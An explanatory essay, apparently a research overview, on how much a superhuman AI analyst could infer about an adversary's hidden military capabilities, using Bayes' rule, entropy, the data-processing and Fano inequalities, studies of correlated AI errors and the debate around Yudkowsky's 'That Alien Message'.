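# What a superhuman analyst could and could not infer about an adversary's hidden capabilities

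## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Intelligence analysts try to work out what other states conceal about their armed forces, using satellite images, intercepted signals, physical samples, documents and informants' reports. AI systems may become better at this work than any human expert, and people disagree about how much such a superhuman analyst would learn. Some argue that no analyst, however intelligent, can recover facts that the available evidence does not contain. Others argue that human analysts extract only a small part of the information in that evidence, so a superhuman analyst would learn far more from it.

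Both statements can be true, so the dispute is largely about how much a well-equipped intelligence service's files already reveal about any particular fact, and how much of that its people have missed.

The stakes are highest for nuclear weapons. In an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the former White House technology official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain that deterrence rests on the second-strike force, the weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate, chiefly submarines and mobile missiles. To destroy a rival's whole arsenal in one blow, a state would have to know where every weapon was. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will give any state that knowledge, because defenders have cheap countermeasures and a single submarine that escaped might carry as many as 200 warheads. But they allow for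 dangerous periods in which AI advances faster than rivals adapt. Winter-Levy adds that rivals would see a state filling the ocean with new sensors, but might not notice if it suddenly became much better at reading the data it already collects.

### Three kinds of hidden fact

A hidden fact is something currently true about an adversary that the adversary tries to keep secret. Three kinds come up often.

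The hidden facts about an adversary's capabilities are of three kinds. The first is the design of a weapon, including how well it performs. Joseph Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, gave a US commission on intelligence the example of the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet mobile missile. The second is the number and location of forces, such as how many launchers a state owns and which shelter holds a given launcher tonight. The third is whether a programme exists. The Cuban missile crisis is an example, which Jack Zlotnick uses several times in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. In the summer of 1962, before American aircraft had photographed the sites, analysts in Washington did not know whether the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba that could reach deep into the United States.

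### What a clue is worth

Suppose a state has one missile launcher and 64 shelters, and an outside analyst has no reason to think the launcher is more likely to be in one shelter than another. The odds in favour of the hypothesis that it is in shelter 17 are then 1 to 63.

Now the analyst intercepts a radio transmission from the launcher. Its bearing places the launcher somewhere in the northern half of the field, which has 32 shelters, number 17 among them. Bayes' rule gives the effect of this clue on the odds:

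$$\text{revised odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the launcher is in shelter 17, the probability of a signal from the north is 1. If it is in one of the 63 other shelters, 31 of which are northern, the probability is 31/63. The likelihood ratio is therefore 63/31, a little over 2, which changes the odds from 1 to 63 to 1 to 31. Counting gives the same answer, since 32 shelters remain.

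Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on the method, wrote the rule as R = PL. His example is a foreign army that moves troops to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio L is 2 and the odds of war double. A clue that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks.

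Weak clues can add up to a strong conclusion. Suppose that analysts have no radio signal but find a trace at shelter 17, such as fresh tyre marks, that is nine times as probable if the launcher is there. The trace raises the odds that the launcher is there from 1:63 to 1:7, a probability of one in eight. A second trace of equal strength raises the odds to 9:7, and a third raises them to 81:7, a probability of 92 percent. In the CIA's trials, analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each item, and a machine updated the odds. Zlotnick explained that the work was divided this way because some psychologists had found people better at appraising one item than at combining many. If they were right, a machine should be able to improve on human analysts' conclusions by combining the same evidence better.

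The multiplication works only when the clues are independent, meaning that under each hypothesis the probability of one does not depend on whether the others have turned up. If a decoy truck would leave the same three traces as a launcher, the likelihood ratio between "launcher" and "decoy" stays at 1 however many the analyst finds. Zlotnick describes the same problem in warning of war. In his example, a large power threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops towards the border. By then the only believable alternative to invasion is heavy pressure short of invasion. The troop movement fits that almost as well, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 at the time, even though it looks decisive in hindsight.

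### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Odds are convenient for testing one hypothesis, but bits are easier to use for measuring an analyst's uncertainty across all the possibilities. The bit is the unit of the theory Claude Shannon (1948) developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for engineers who had to reproduce messages accurately at a distance. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. David MacKay (2002), in a draft of his textbook on the subject, illustrates this with a game in which six yes-or-no questions are enough to find any whole number from 0 to 63, because each question can halve the remaining possibilities. Finding the launcher among its 64 shelters works the same way, so the analyst starts with 6 bits of uncertainty. The intercepted signal rules out half the shelters, which supplies 1 bit of information and leaves 5 bits of uncertainty.

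When the possibilities are not equally likely, the uncertainty is smaller. The general measure is entropy,

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of possibility $i$. With 64 equal chances it comes to 6 bits, the most it can be. Suppose the analyst knows, from long study of this army's habits, that crews spend half their nights in the shelter nearest the barracks and spread the rest evenly. The entropy falls to about 4 bits, before anybody has observed anything about tonight. That is what background knowledge does, whether it comes from physics, engineering, economics or history.

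Mutual information is the number of bits by which the evidence reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the hidden fact:

$$I(X;E) = H(X) - H(X|E)$$

Here $X$ is the hidden fact, $E$ is the evidence, and $H(X|E)$ is the average entropy that remains once the analyst has the evidence. A bearing that reliably separates north from south has 1 bit of mutual information with the launcher's position. If the equipment gets the direction wrong one time in ten, the figure drops to 0.53 bits. A look inside a single shelter provides only about 0.12 bits. It would reveal the launcher's position if the launcher were there, but 63 times out of 64 it only rules out one shelter.

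Mutual information is an average, so it can make an important question look small. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret weapons programme at one in a thousand. By MacKay's figures, the entropy of that yes-or-no question is 0.011 bits, but learning that the programme exists would provide 10 bits. To reach even odds, the analyst would need clues with a combined likelihood ratio of 999. This is partly why hidden programmes are hard to assess. The right answer is usually "no", so an analyst who always gives it will have an excellent record but miss every programme that exists.

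### Collection-limited and analysis-limited questions

If the intelligence service's files contain 4 of the 6 bits but its analysts have extracted only 1, they still have 32 possible shelters. A perfect reader of the same files would typically narrow the possibilities to 4 shelters, but nobody could narrow those 4 to 1 without a new observation.

An open question is analysis-limited if the evidence contains the answer but nobody has extracted it, and collection-limited if the evidence does not contain the answer. The launcher's position is analysis-limited until it has been narrowed to 4 shelters, and collection-limited after that. Those who stress the limits of intelligence rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no processing of the evidence can increase its mutual information with the hidden fact, so no analyst can extract more than 4 bits here. Their opponents stress usable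 information, the part that an analyst with given models and computing power can extract, and point to the 3 bits that the human analysts did not extract. Most of the dispute is over which questions are analysis-limited and which are collection-limited.

An analyst who has failed to find an answer cannot easily know whether the files lack it or contain it in a form no human would recognise. Even in hindsight, a question can be hard to classify. In 1962 Cuban refugees reported objects near Havana that resembled medium-range missiles. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst who doubted these reports may well have done so because shipping missiles to Cuba seemed too foolish for Moscow to do. To that extent the question was analysis-limited, because analysts had relevant evidence and discounted it. But the refugees' reliability was uncertain, and confirming the missiles took new evidence, in the form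 of photographs.

The argument over better evidence versus better reasoning is older than modern AI. Zlotnick has a practical intelligence officer say that getting more evidence that needs almost no interpretation would help more than any formal logic for reasoning from doubtful clues. The advocate of Bayes agrees, but replies that analysts must still do the best they can with the evidence they have.

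### Secrets and mysteries

In the same testimony Nye, a former chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, separated secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that someone knows and a spy could in principle steal, like the size of that SS-20 warhead. A mystery is something nobody can yet know. His example was whether Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, would still be in power a year later, which stealing Yeltsin's papers would not have revealed because Yeltsin did not know either.

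Sources differ on where the line between secrets and mysteries falls. Geopolitic.ro (2024) quotes the Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which counts an enemy's order of battle and even its intentions as knowable, but classes what a leader truly believes as a mystery. By Nye's test, a leader's belief looks more like a secret, since the leader presumably knows it. Designs, numbers, locations and programmes are secrets on either account, so the dispute about hidden capabilities is about secrets.

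Some well-known arguments about the limits of superintelligence apply mainly to mysteries. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue from chaos theory that small uncertainties in some systems grow exponentially, so even unlimited intelligence could not predict those systems for long. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. This limits forecasting, but it does not prevent anybody from learning which shelter holds the launcher now, because the crew already knows.

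Secrets and mysteries are hard to separate when the hidden fact keeps changing. Zlotnick calls this nonstationarity and says evidence then has a limited life-span. If the crew draws lots every evening and drives to whichever shelter comes up, last night's bearing doesn't help locate them tonight. Tomorrow's shelter is a mystery in Nye's sense until the crew draws lots for it.

### Where the two sides part

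Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree on four matters of fact, each of which can change which of the two classes a question belongs to.

1. **How far human experts fall short of what the evidence allows.** Heninger and Johnson note that a superintelligence can have little room above humans for two opposite reasons: the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no intelligence can do it well. A large gain requires a task that falls between these, and whether reading sparse evidence is such a task is something one can test by giving AI systems and experts the same material.

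2. **Which facts background knowledge can supply.** A warhead has to obey physics, so a good physicist can rule out most imaginable designs without seeing one. No law of physics favours shelter 17. Nye compared secretly obtained information to a few fine pieces of a jigsaw, with open sources providing the picture on the box. He also gave a case in which general knowledge would mislead. From Iran's own facilities one could have estimated in 1996 that it needed about ten years to make a nuclear weapon, but material or experts smuggled out of the former Soviet Union might have shortened that dramatically.

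3. **Whether the adversary controls the evidence.** Soviet leaders gave public assurances in 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. A better analyst may see through a clumsy deception, but an adversary who can make launcher and decoy produce identical traces has set the likelihood ratio to 1 for analysts of any ability. AI may help the deceiver too, as Lalwani notes, citing the RAND scholar Edward Geist.

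4. **Whether the analyst can gather more.** The data-processing inequality caps what anyone can draw from evidence already in hand and puts no cap on evidence that an analyst could go and get. The choice of observation makes a great difference. Someone who checks one shelter at a time may need 63 looks to be sure of finding the launcher, while six observations that each halve the remaining shelters will find it every time. It is another matter whether a guarded missile field offers six such observations, and whether its owners would move the launcher after noticing the second.

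## The case that intelligence cannot recover what the evidence lacks

An analyst draws conclusions about a hidden fact from relevant observations and prior knowledge, and thinking harder adds to neither. People who doubt that a superintelligence could work out a rival's secrets usually have something like this in mind. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues that data limit what any mind can achieve, biological or artificial. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, overtook centuries of human experience in days because it could generate almost unlimited data by playing against itself. The world at large offers no such supply. The essay says that people who reply that a superintelligence would just know how to do something unprecedented are appealing to a miracle.

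The essay is mostly about learning by trial and error, whereas an intelligence analyst must answer a question from an existing file. Information theory gives a more exact version of the argument for that situation, one that does not depend on how the analyst thinks.

### What no analyst can do with a file

Let X be the hidden fact, E the evidence and A the analyst's conclusion. They form a chain:

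$$X \rightarrow E \rightarrow A$$

The arrows mean that the hidden fact influences the conclusion only through the evidence. That is the only requirement, so the analyst can be a person, a committee or an AI system of any size, and can even make choices at random.

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. The rule is that the information two things carry together about X equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds to it. Since either can come first, there are two ways to write the total:

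$$I(X;E,A) = I(X;E) + I(X;A|E) = I(X;A) + I(X;E|A)$$

The term $I(X;A|E)$ is what the conclusion adds for someone who already has the evidence. Because the fact reaches the conclusion only through the evidence, this term is zero, which leaves

$$I(X;A) = I(X;E) - I(X;E|A) \le I(X;E)$$

The last step holds because mutual information is never negative. The result is the data-processing inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) proves it slightly differently, using the fact that extra information cannot raise average uncertainty.

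The subtracted term, $I(X;E|A)$, is the information about the hidden fact that the analyst has not extracted from the file. In the missile field where the files held 4 bits and the analysts had extracted 1, it is 3 bits. A better analyst can reduce it to zero at best, since it cannot be negative.

Translating an intercept, summarising a thousand reports, fitting a statistical model or thinking for a century cannot add to the information the file held at the start. Suppose software sharpens a blurred photograph and turns a smear on the back of a truck into a missile tube. The smear may already have been more probable for a missile truck than for a crane, and the software made that visible to a human eye. Or the software may have drawn a tube because it had learned from other photographs what missile trucks look like. In that case the tube comes from background knowledge and does not make the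 photograph better evidence of a launcher.

No analyst, however intelligent, can learn anything about a fact from evidence that contains no information about it. For example, a message encrypted with perfect secrecy gives no information about its contents to anyone without the key.

### From missing bits to wrong answers

Bits are an abstract way to keep score. Fano's inequality converts them into a minimum rate of error, and Scarlett and Cevher explain it by imagining somebody who has heard the analyst's answer and wants to know the truth. That person can start by asking whether the answer is right, which resolves at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, the truth is one of the other possibilities, and finding out which takes a limited number of further bits. With M possibilities and an error probability of $P_e$, this gives

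$$H(X|A) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(M-1)$$

where $H_2(P_e)$ is the entropy of the question whether the analyst is wrong, never more than 1 bit.

Take one launcher in 64 shelters, so M is 64 and the analyst starts with 6 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the evidence carries 2 of them. By the data-processing inequality the analyst's answer carries at most 2 as well, so at least 4 remain. The logarithm of 63 is just under 6. Therefore 4 is at most $1 + 6P_e$, and

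$$P_e \ge \frac{4-1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Any analyst, however intelligent, will name the wrong shelter about half the time or more. Being right nine times in ten requires evidence that carries at least 4.9 of the 6 bits.

With 2 bits of evidence, the analyst can be right at most half the time, and with many kinds of evidence the success rate is much lower. A bearing that reliably picks out one quarter of the field carries 2 bits and leaves 16 equally likely shelters, so the analyst is right one time in 16. An informant who learns the exact shelter one night in three, and otherwise stays silent, also supplies 2 bits on average, and the analyst is right 34 percent of the time overall. A tipster who names a shelter every night and is right half the time brings the analyst up to Fano's limit.

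Suppose that an army hides ten launchers, each in its own field of 64 shelters, and that each launcher's traces carry 2 bits about its own location and nothing about the others. The chance of locating all ten is then at most about one half to the tenth power, or roughly one in a thousand. The best possible analyst would typically locate about five, leaving the other five able to retaliate. To have an even chance of locating all ten, the analyst would need more than 5.2 of the 6 bits on every launcher.

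That example depends heavily on the assumption that each launcher's traces reveal nothing about the others. If instead one informant at headquarters sees the whole deployment list one night in three, he also supplies an average of 2 bits per launcher, but on those nights he reveals all ten locations. This is consistent with Fano's inequality, which limits the chance of locating all ten to 35 percent when the evidence carries 20 of the 60 bits. An army whose units share a radio network, a fuel depot or a planning office may therefore be much easier to find than a launcher-by-launcher calculation would suggest.

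An attacker with spare warheads may not need to identify the exact shelter. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for answers that only have to be close. With the same 2 bits, an attacker who can cover any two shelters still misses at least 40 percent of the time, and one who can cover four misses at least 25 percent of the time. For an attacker who can cover eight, the bound falls to zero, so it no longer guarantees any misses. Doubling the number of shelters covered helps the attacker about as much as one more bit of information.

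For yes-or-no questions, the simplified arithmetic gives a negative minimum error rate, so the full formula is needed. If a secret programme is as likely as not to exist and the evidence carries half a bit of information about it, any analyst will be wrong at least 11 percent of the time. When the programme is very unlikely to exist, even the full formula is of little use, because an analyst who always answers "no" is almost never wrong.

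### Facts that would leave the same evidence

When evidence is merely noisy, more of it helps. The direction-finder confuses north with south one time in ten, but if its errors are independent, twenty bearings settle almost for certain which half of the field the launcher is in. Another million bearings would add almost nothing, because a bearing is equally likely to read "north" for each of the 32 northern shelters. Any number of bearings can supply at most 1 bit in total about the launcher's location.

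A hidden fact is non-identifiable when two or more values of it would produce the same evidence. For noisy evidence, this means every possible set of observations is equally probable under each of those values. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1 for any clue the analyst could find, so no clue can change the odds set by background knowledge. In the example, bearings can identify which half of the field but not which shelter. A real case is the yield of an underground nuclear test, because a larger explosion in one kind of rock can shake the ground as much as a smaller one in another.

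A different kind of observation, such as a photograph, can break such a tie, and so can background knowledge that favours one value. If the analyst knows that shelters 20 to 32 flood every spring, a launcher detected in the north in April is probably in one of the others.

Greater reasoning power does not break a tie between explanations that fit the evidence equally well, though it may hide the tie. *Information mechanics* (Isomura, 2026) makes this point about inference in general, in brains as well as machines. An agent that follows Bayes' rule perfectly is guaranteed only to be consistent with its own model of how the observations arose, and the same observations may support many consistent explanations. The paper shows that processing can move information about hidden causes around inside a system but cannot create it. For a non-identifiable fact, then, a superhuman analyst could write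 a more detailed and persuasive case for 20 kilotons than any human could, and an equally good case for 40 kilotons. A reader who saw only one of them might easily mistake its persuasiveness for evidence.

### More analysts, same source

A state with plenty of computing power could run ten thousand copies of its best AI system on the same file and combine their reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) examines what this achieves. The title borrows from computer security, where a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara's opening example is a firm that may default on its debts. Three analysts predict that it will, one from its audited accounts, one from its banks' payment data and one from interviews with its suppliers. Three others write different and detailed arguments that all derive from the same credit-rating report, so the second group has only one source.

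Bara's "no-minting" proposition is that any number of reports derived solely from the evidence E together carry no more information about the hidden fact than E does. The proof uses the data-processing inequality again, with all the reports in place of the analyst's conclusion. The proposition holds for any process that turns E into reports, so it applies however many analysts there are and however intelligent they are.

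This does not make every report after the first worthless. A copy of a report repeats its mistakes and adds nothing, whereas a fresh reading of the source may pick up what the first reader missed. Bara models the difference with a document that gives a quantity with some error of its own, of variance $\sigma^2$, and readers who each add an error of variance $\nu^2$. If $\gamma$ is the correlation between different readers' errors, the average of m readings has an error variance of

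$$\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2 + \frac{(1-\gamma)\nu^2}{m}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, the readers all make the same errors, so extra readings change nothing. When $\gamma$ is 0, the readers' errors average out and the total approaches $\sigma^2$, the document's own error, which only another source can reduce.

Bara then measured these quantities on a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and had to work out each company's total revenue. Each memo stated one revenue figure outright and gave two more in relation to other numbers. True revenues averaged 500, and the memos' typical error was 50. If the model had made independent mistakes on each reading, 32 readings should have cut its typical error from 87 to 52. The measured error fell only from 96 to 87, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes on the same memo. The correlation between its errors on repeated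 readings was about 0.72, so even unlimited re-reading by this model would leave an error of about 79.

Both sides of the dispute can use this result. No reader could have got below 50 from the memo alone, but the memo contained enough information to get from 79 to 50. This reader could not extract that information however often it tried, though a better reader, or one that made different mistakes, could have.

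The experiment also shows that treating reports from the same memo as independent produces false confidence. When Bara combined 32 such reports, the resulting 95 percent intervals contained the truth only 26 percent of the time, against 94 percent for a single report. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, the same method's intervals contained the truth 93 percent of the time. The study used one small model and one artificial kind of document, so the exact figures will not carry over to intelligence work. The mechanism probably will, and a service that counted agreement among its AI analysts as corroboration would become more confident without learning anything.

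An intelligence service may be unable to tell from the reports themselves whether they are independent or copied. Suppose two reports agree on a yes-or-no question that started at even odds, and each source is right 70 percent of the time. If the reports are independent, the probability that they are right is 84.5 percent. If one is a copy of the other, it is still 70 percent. Bara proves that no rule based only on the reports can be correct in both cases. The service cannot identify whether two reports share an origin until somebody traces where they came from.

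*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) finds a similar limit on checking answers, as opposed to producing them. A check multiplies the odds that a candidate answer is correct by the check's likelihood ratio, however the answer was produced. A superhuman analyst may think of hypotheses about a rival's programme that no human would. But if the file fits the true hypothesis and a false one equally well, checking against the file has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot separate them. Voting among analysts doesn't help either. Their votes carry no information when each analyst does no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, and a larger committee can still be wrong when its members share a cause of error.

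### What chaos has to do with it

The best-known essay against the idea of an all-knowing AI is by Heninger and Johnson, who wrote it for the research group AI Impacts. They assume a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and unlimited memory and computing power, constrained only by the laws of physics, so any limit on it also applies to everything less intelligent. They argue against Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a mind that knew all the forces and positions in nature at one instant could calculate the whole future.

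Nobody can know the present state of a chaotic system exactly, and because errors grow exponentially, better measurement does little to extend a forecast. If the error doubles every day, a thousandfold improvement in the initial measurement adds only about ten days. Instruments can improve only so far, because quantum mechanics imposes a minimum uncertainty at the atomic scale, and chaos can magnify that uncertainty to visible size surprisingly fast.

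Nearly all of this concerns prediction, so it does not apply to present facts that stay the same. A blueprint that an agent stole ten years ago still describes the warhead if nobody has changed the design. The premise that every measuring device has finite precision does apply to hidden present facts, so some differences never appear in the evidence. But when errors don't grow exponentially, better instruments help far more, and a camera with ten times the resolution shows details a tenth the size.

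Mobile forces are an intermediate case. If a satellite photographed a launcher on Monday, its location on Friday is a question about the present, but the analyst must forecast four days of the crew's decisions to answer it. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle, though they consider it unsettled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. A crew can also make its movements unpredictable by drawing lots to choose its next shelter.

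They also concede that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when a particular outcome is not, and that a superintelligence could be better at finding those statistics than people have been. The equivalent for the missile field is a better estimate of how often crews use each shelter.

### Nobody knows how high the ceiling is

These theorems establish that inference from evidence has a limit. Settling an argument about a particular secret would also require knowing where that limit lies, which nobody can calculate for real intelligence problems.

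Such a number would help an intelligence service decide, for each of its open questions, whether to hire analysts or launch satellites. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the limits of forecasting, explains how researchers use estimated ceilings to decide where to direct their effort. A better method is worth looking for when the best existing one falls far short of the ceiling, but not when it is already close, even if its accuracy is low.

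Research on human movement shows how hard it is to calculate the limit on prediction accuracy, even with plenty of data. According to *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016), Song and colleagues used mobile-phone records to estimate the entropy of people's location sequences, then used Fano's inequality to convert it into a maximum accuracy for predicting the next place. For most users the maximum was 93 percent. Smith and colleagues counted only the places a person could reach next and got a maximum of 81 to 85 percent, because the same entropy over fewer possibilities means more unavoidable errors.

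Neural networks later exceeded ceilings of this kind. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) found that recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, significantly beat the calculated maximum on records that covered long periods. The mathematics was sound, but the people who applied it had in effect assumed that movements have no memory, so they overestimated the entropy. Researchers could discover the error because they had long records and could check predictions against where people actually went. An intelligence service has one adversary, few solved cases and no independent list of the right answers. If it made the same mistake about its own secrets, it would believe they were safe when they could already be inferred from the evidence.

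Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, works with an identity that explains the difficulty. Suppose the analyst assigns a probability to every shelter and afterwards pays a penalty of $\log_2(1/q)$, where q is the probability given to the true one. The average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\text{average penalty} = H(X|E) + \text{cost of using the wrong probabilities}$$

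The entropy $H(X|E)$ is the uncertainty that the evidence leaves for any analyst. The rest of the average penalty comes from the analyst's own errors, and it is zero only if the analyst assigns exactly the right probabilities given the evidence. Someone who scores past cases sees only the total. An average penalty of 5 bits might mean that the evidence leaves 5 bits open and the analysts are perfect, or that it leaves 2 bits open and the analysts' errors add 3. To tell these apart, one would have to know the right probabilities already.

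An analyst's success in extracting information sets only a lower bound on how much the evidence contains. If someone extracts 3 bits from a file, the file held at least 3, but no number of failures to extract a fourth proves that it isn't there. An upper bound is available when the evidence is very simple, like the bearing that can only be north or south, which carries at most one bit. For richer evidence, the obvious upper bound is its size, since a file of n binary digits carries at most n bits about anything. But that bound can be too loose to be useful, since a one-megabyte photograph has 8 million binary digits and the launcher's position takes only 6 bits to specify.

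The quantities in the theorems also don't account for the effort of extracting information. By Isomura's measure, any internal state from which one could reconstruct the observations without loss is as informative about the hidden cause as the observations themselves, so a hard disk holding a copy of them qualifies. The data-processing inequality does not cover how much usable information that copy holds for a given analyst.

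Finally, the ceiling applies to the evidence and the analyst's background knowledge together, which can be far more than the case file contains. With K for background knowledge, the chain rule gives the total as

$$I(X;E,K) = I(X;K) + I(X;E|K)$$

and the last term can be much larger than $I(X;E)$. Suppose that an intercepted call has a crew member complaining that thunder shook the shelter doors at 21:40. By itself this reveals nothing about which of the 64 shelters he is in. Public records of lightning strikes reveal nothing about it either. Anyone who has both can narrow the field to the few shelters that were under the storm.

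An AI system brings a great deal of background knowledge (K) with it. Bara points out that a language model's parameters contain information from its training, so even a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it. To keep this knowledge out of the experiment, Bara had to invent companies and check that the model could not guess their revenues from their names. Nobody can take that precaution with a real missile programme, because its engineers went to universities, published papers and bought parts from firms with catalogues, and a model may have learned about any of these in training. Bara concludes that any account of where a model's answer came from has to include its training as well as the documents it retrieved.

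## The case that the same evidence holds far more than humans read

People who expect far more from a superhuman analyst than from human ones usually accept that evidence limits what can be inferred, but they think humans work so far below that limit that it hardly matters. The best-known statement of this view is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. It responds to people who told him that a finite amount of data can teach only so much.

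### A message from the stars

In the story, the average human IQ is 140 and physicists of Einstein's ability are common. One night stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People read the changes as a binary message, which ends after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. Because the message nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, they work out that it is a grid of 256 rows, each with 512 cells of 32 bits.

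After years of work, two serious theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it shows a cellular automaton, a pattern that a fixed rule updates step by step. To guard against theories that fit the noise, the researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics. By the fifth, the researchers can predict almost exactly what they will see.

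Yudkowsky accepts the same theoretical limits that the sceptics rely on. Each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. He objects that people hear "bounded" and assume the bound is close to what they are used to. Twenty bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and the first grid has more than four million bits.

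His standard for a perfect reader is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations. It roughly halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A theory that takes 8,000 bits to write down therefore needs about 8,000 bits of relevant evidence to overcome its low starting weight. No real machine can run the method, because it requires infinite computing power, but it shows how much room there is to improve on human performance.

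Yudkowsky concludes from this that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might even guess general relativity from a single frame that showed how a blade of grass bends.

### Whether three frames are enough

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in 2023 that this claim is wrong or at least misleading. Three frames may be enough to infer that solid objects exist in three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating, but many simple explanations fit that acceleration. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force, or objects might naturally speed up. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, so a reasoner who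 prefers simple theories would probably rank it below the others.

The camera also cannot detect the effects that would distinguish these theories. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of under three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. titotal calculates that in ten seconds the apples would move about the width of a hydrogen atom. Calculating from the force and the apples' mass gives more than ten times that distance, which is still far too small for a webcam to see. The difference between general relativity and Newton's theory would be even smaller in such a scene. Astronomers supported general relativity with a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit, and with photographs of starlight that passed close to the sun during an eclipse.

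Each further frame adds less, because the twenty-first frame of a steadily accelerating apple is almost entirely predictable from the first twenty. titotal illustrates how a large amount of data can hold little information with the example of a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on. His post also opens with pictures of an apple and some grass and invites readers to work out how an AI might get from them to general relativity. He had deliberately used computer graphics for both pictures, and the software that made them used no theory of gravity.

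Several commenters replied that titotal had treated the apple as a moving point, whereas a real photograph contains much more. Shadows give the direction and size of the light source, water drops bend light, and the three colour channels respond differently to light. One suggested that electromagnetism would be a more natural route to relativity than gravity. Another argued that a universe of pure Newtonian mechanics could not support apples and grass, so seeing them favours any physics that allows them. titotal answered that three colour readings per pixel are not a spectrum, and that every inference the commenters made from the picture relied on physics they had learned elsewhere.

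Others defended the claim by weakening it. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, and one commenter pointed out that an observation that fits Newton's law of gravity fits Einstein's theory equally well. The frames therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two theories, so whatever probability general relativity has afterwards comes from its simplicity and not from the apple. The claim looks false if it means that a mind could tell from the frames which theory is true, but plausible if it means only that the mind would think of good hypotheses.

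Thinking of the right hypothesis would still help an intelligence service a good deal. An analyst who never seriously considers that Moscow might ship missiles to Cuba will give refugees' reports too little weight, however many arrive. But the apple example also shows that this help is limited, because the evidence must still come from an instrument that can distinguish the right hypothesis from its rivals.

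### A small test of the story

In 2022 a forum user set a puzzle called *Contest*, in the spirit of the story. Readers received an unlabelled binary file with a background story about aliens, and had two weeks to work out what had produced the file. They needed two days, according to the organiser's follow-up, *Alien Message Contest Solution*.

The file held 2,095 numbers. The program that generated it started with three values and followed a simple rule. It takes two numbers x and y from the front of a queue and adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the back. If either has a magnitude above 2, it halves the first one instead. The winning reader reproduced the file exactly in fewer than twenty lines of code.

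The organiser took this as evidence for the power of intelligence, but thought the puzzle had been too easy. Readers had first recognised that the data were in a standard computer format for decimal numbers, which no alien would have used. The file also recorded every step of the process, whereas real measurements usually cover a small part of a larger system. A harder puzzle, *Challenge*, followed, and its file also came from a short program. Its creator said he would be shocked if anyone solved it, and that part of the point was to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs from their output.

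In both puzzles the file contained enough information to identify a short program. What differed was how much of it human readers could use.

### Information that an analyst can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this difference a mathematical definition. They start with a set of models, $\mathcal{V}$, that an observer is able to use. Each model takes the evidence E and assigns a probability to every possible value of the hidden fact X. As in the scoring rule of the previous section, the observer pays a penalty of $\log_2(1/q)$, where q is the probability the model gave to the true value. The observer's remaining uncertainty, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X|E)$, is the lowest average penalty that any model in the set achieves, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(X)$ is the lowest it can achieve without the evidence. The usable information is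 the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(E \to X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(X|E)$$

If the set contains every possible model, the usable information is the ordinary mutual information. With fewer models, the average penalty can only stay the same or rise. So as long as the observer can represent the right starting probabilities, the usable information is at most the mutual information.

In the intercepted call, a crew member complains about thunder at 21:40. If lightning records for that minute narrow the launcher's position from 64 shelters to 4, the call and the records together provide 4 bits of information about it. But if one clerk reads only intercepts, another reads only weather records, and they never talk, neither has any reason to favour one shelter over another. Each clerk's average penalty stays at 6 bits, so the usable information is zero.

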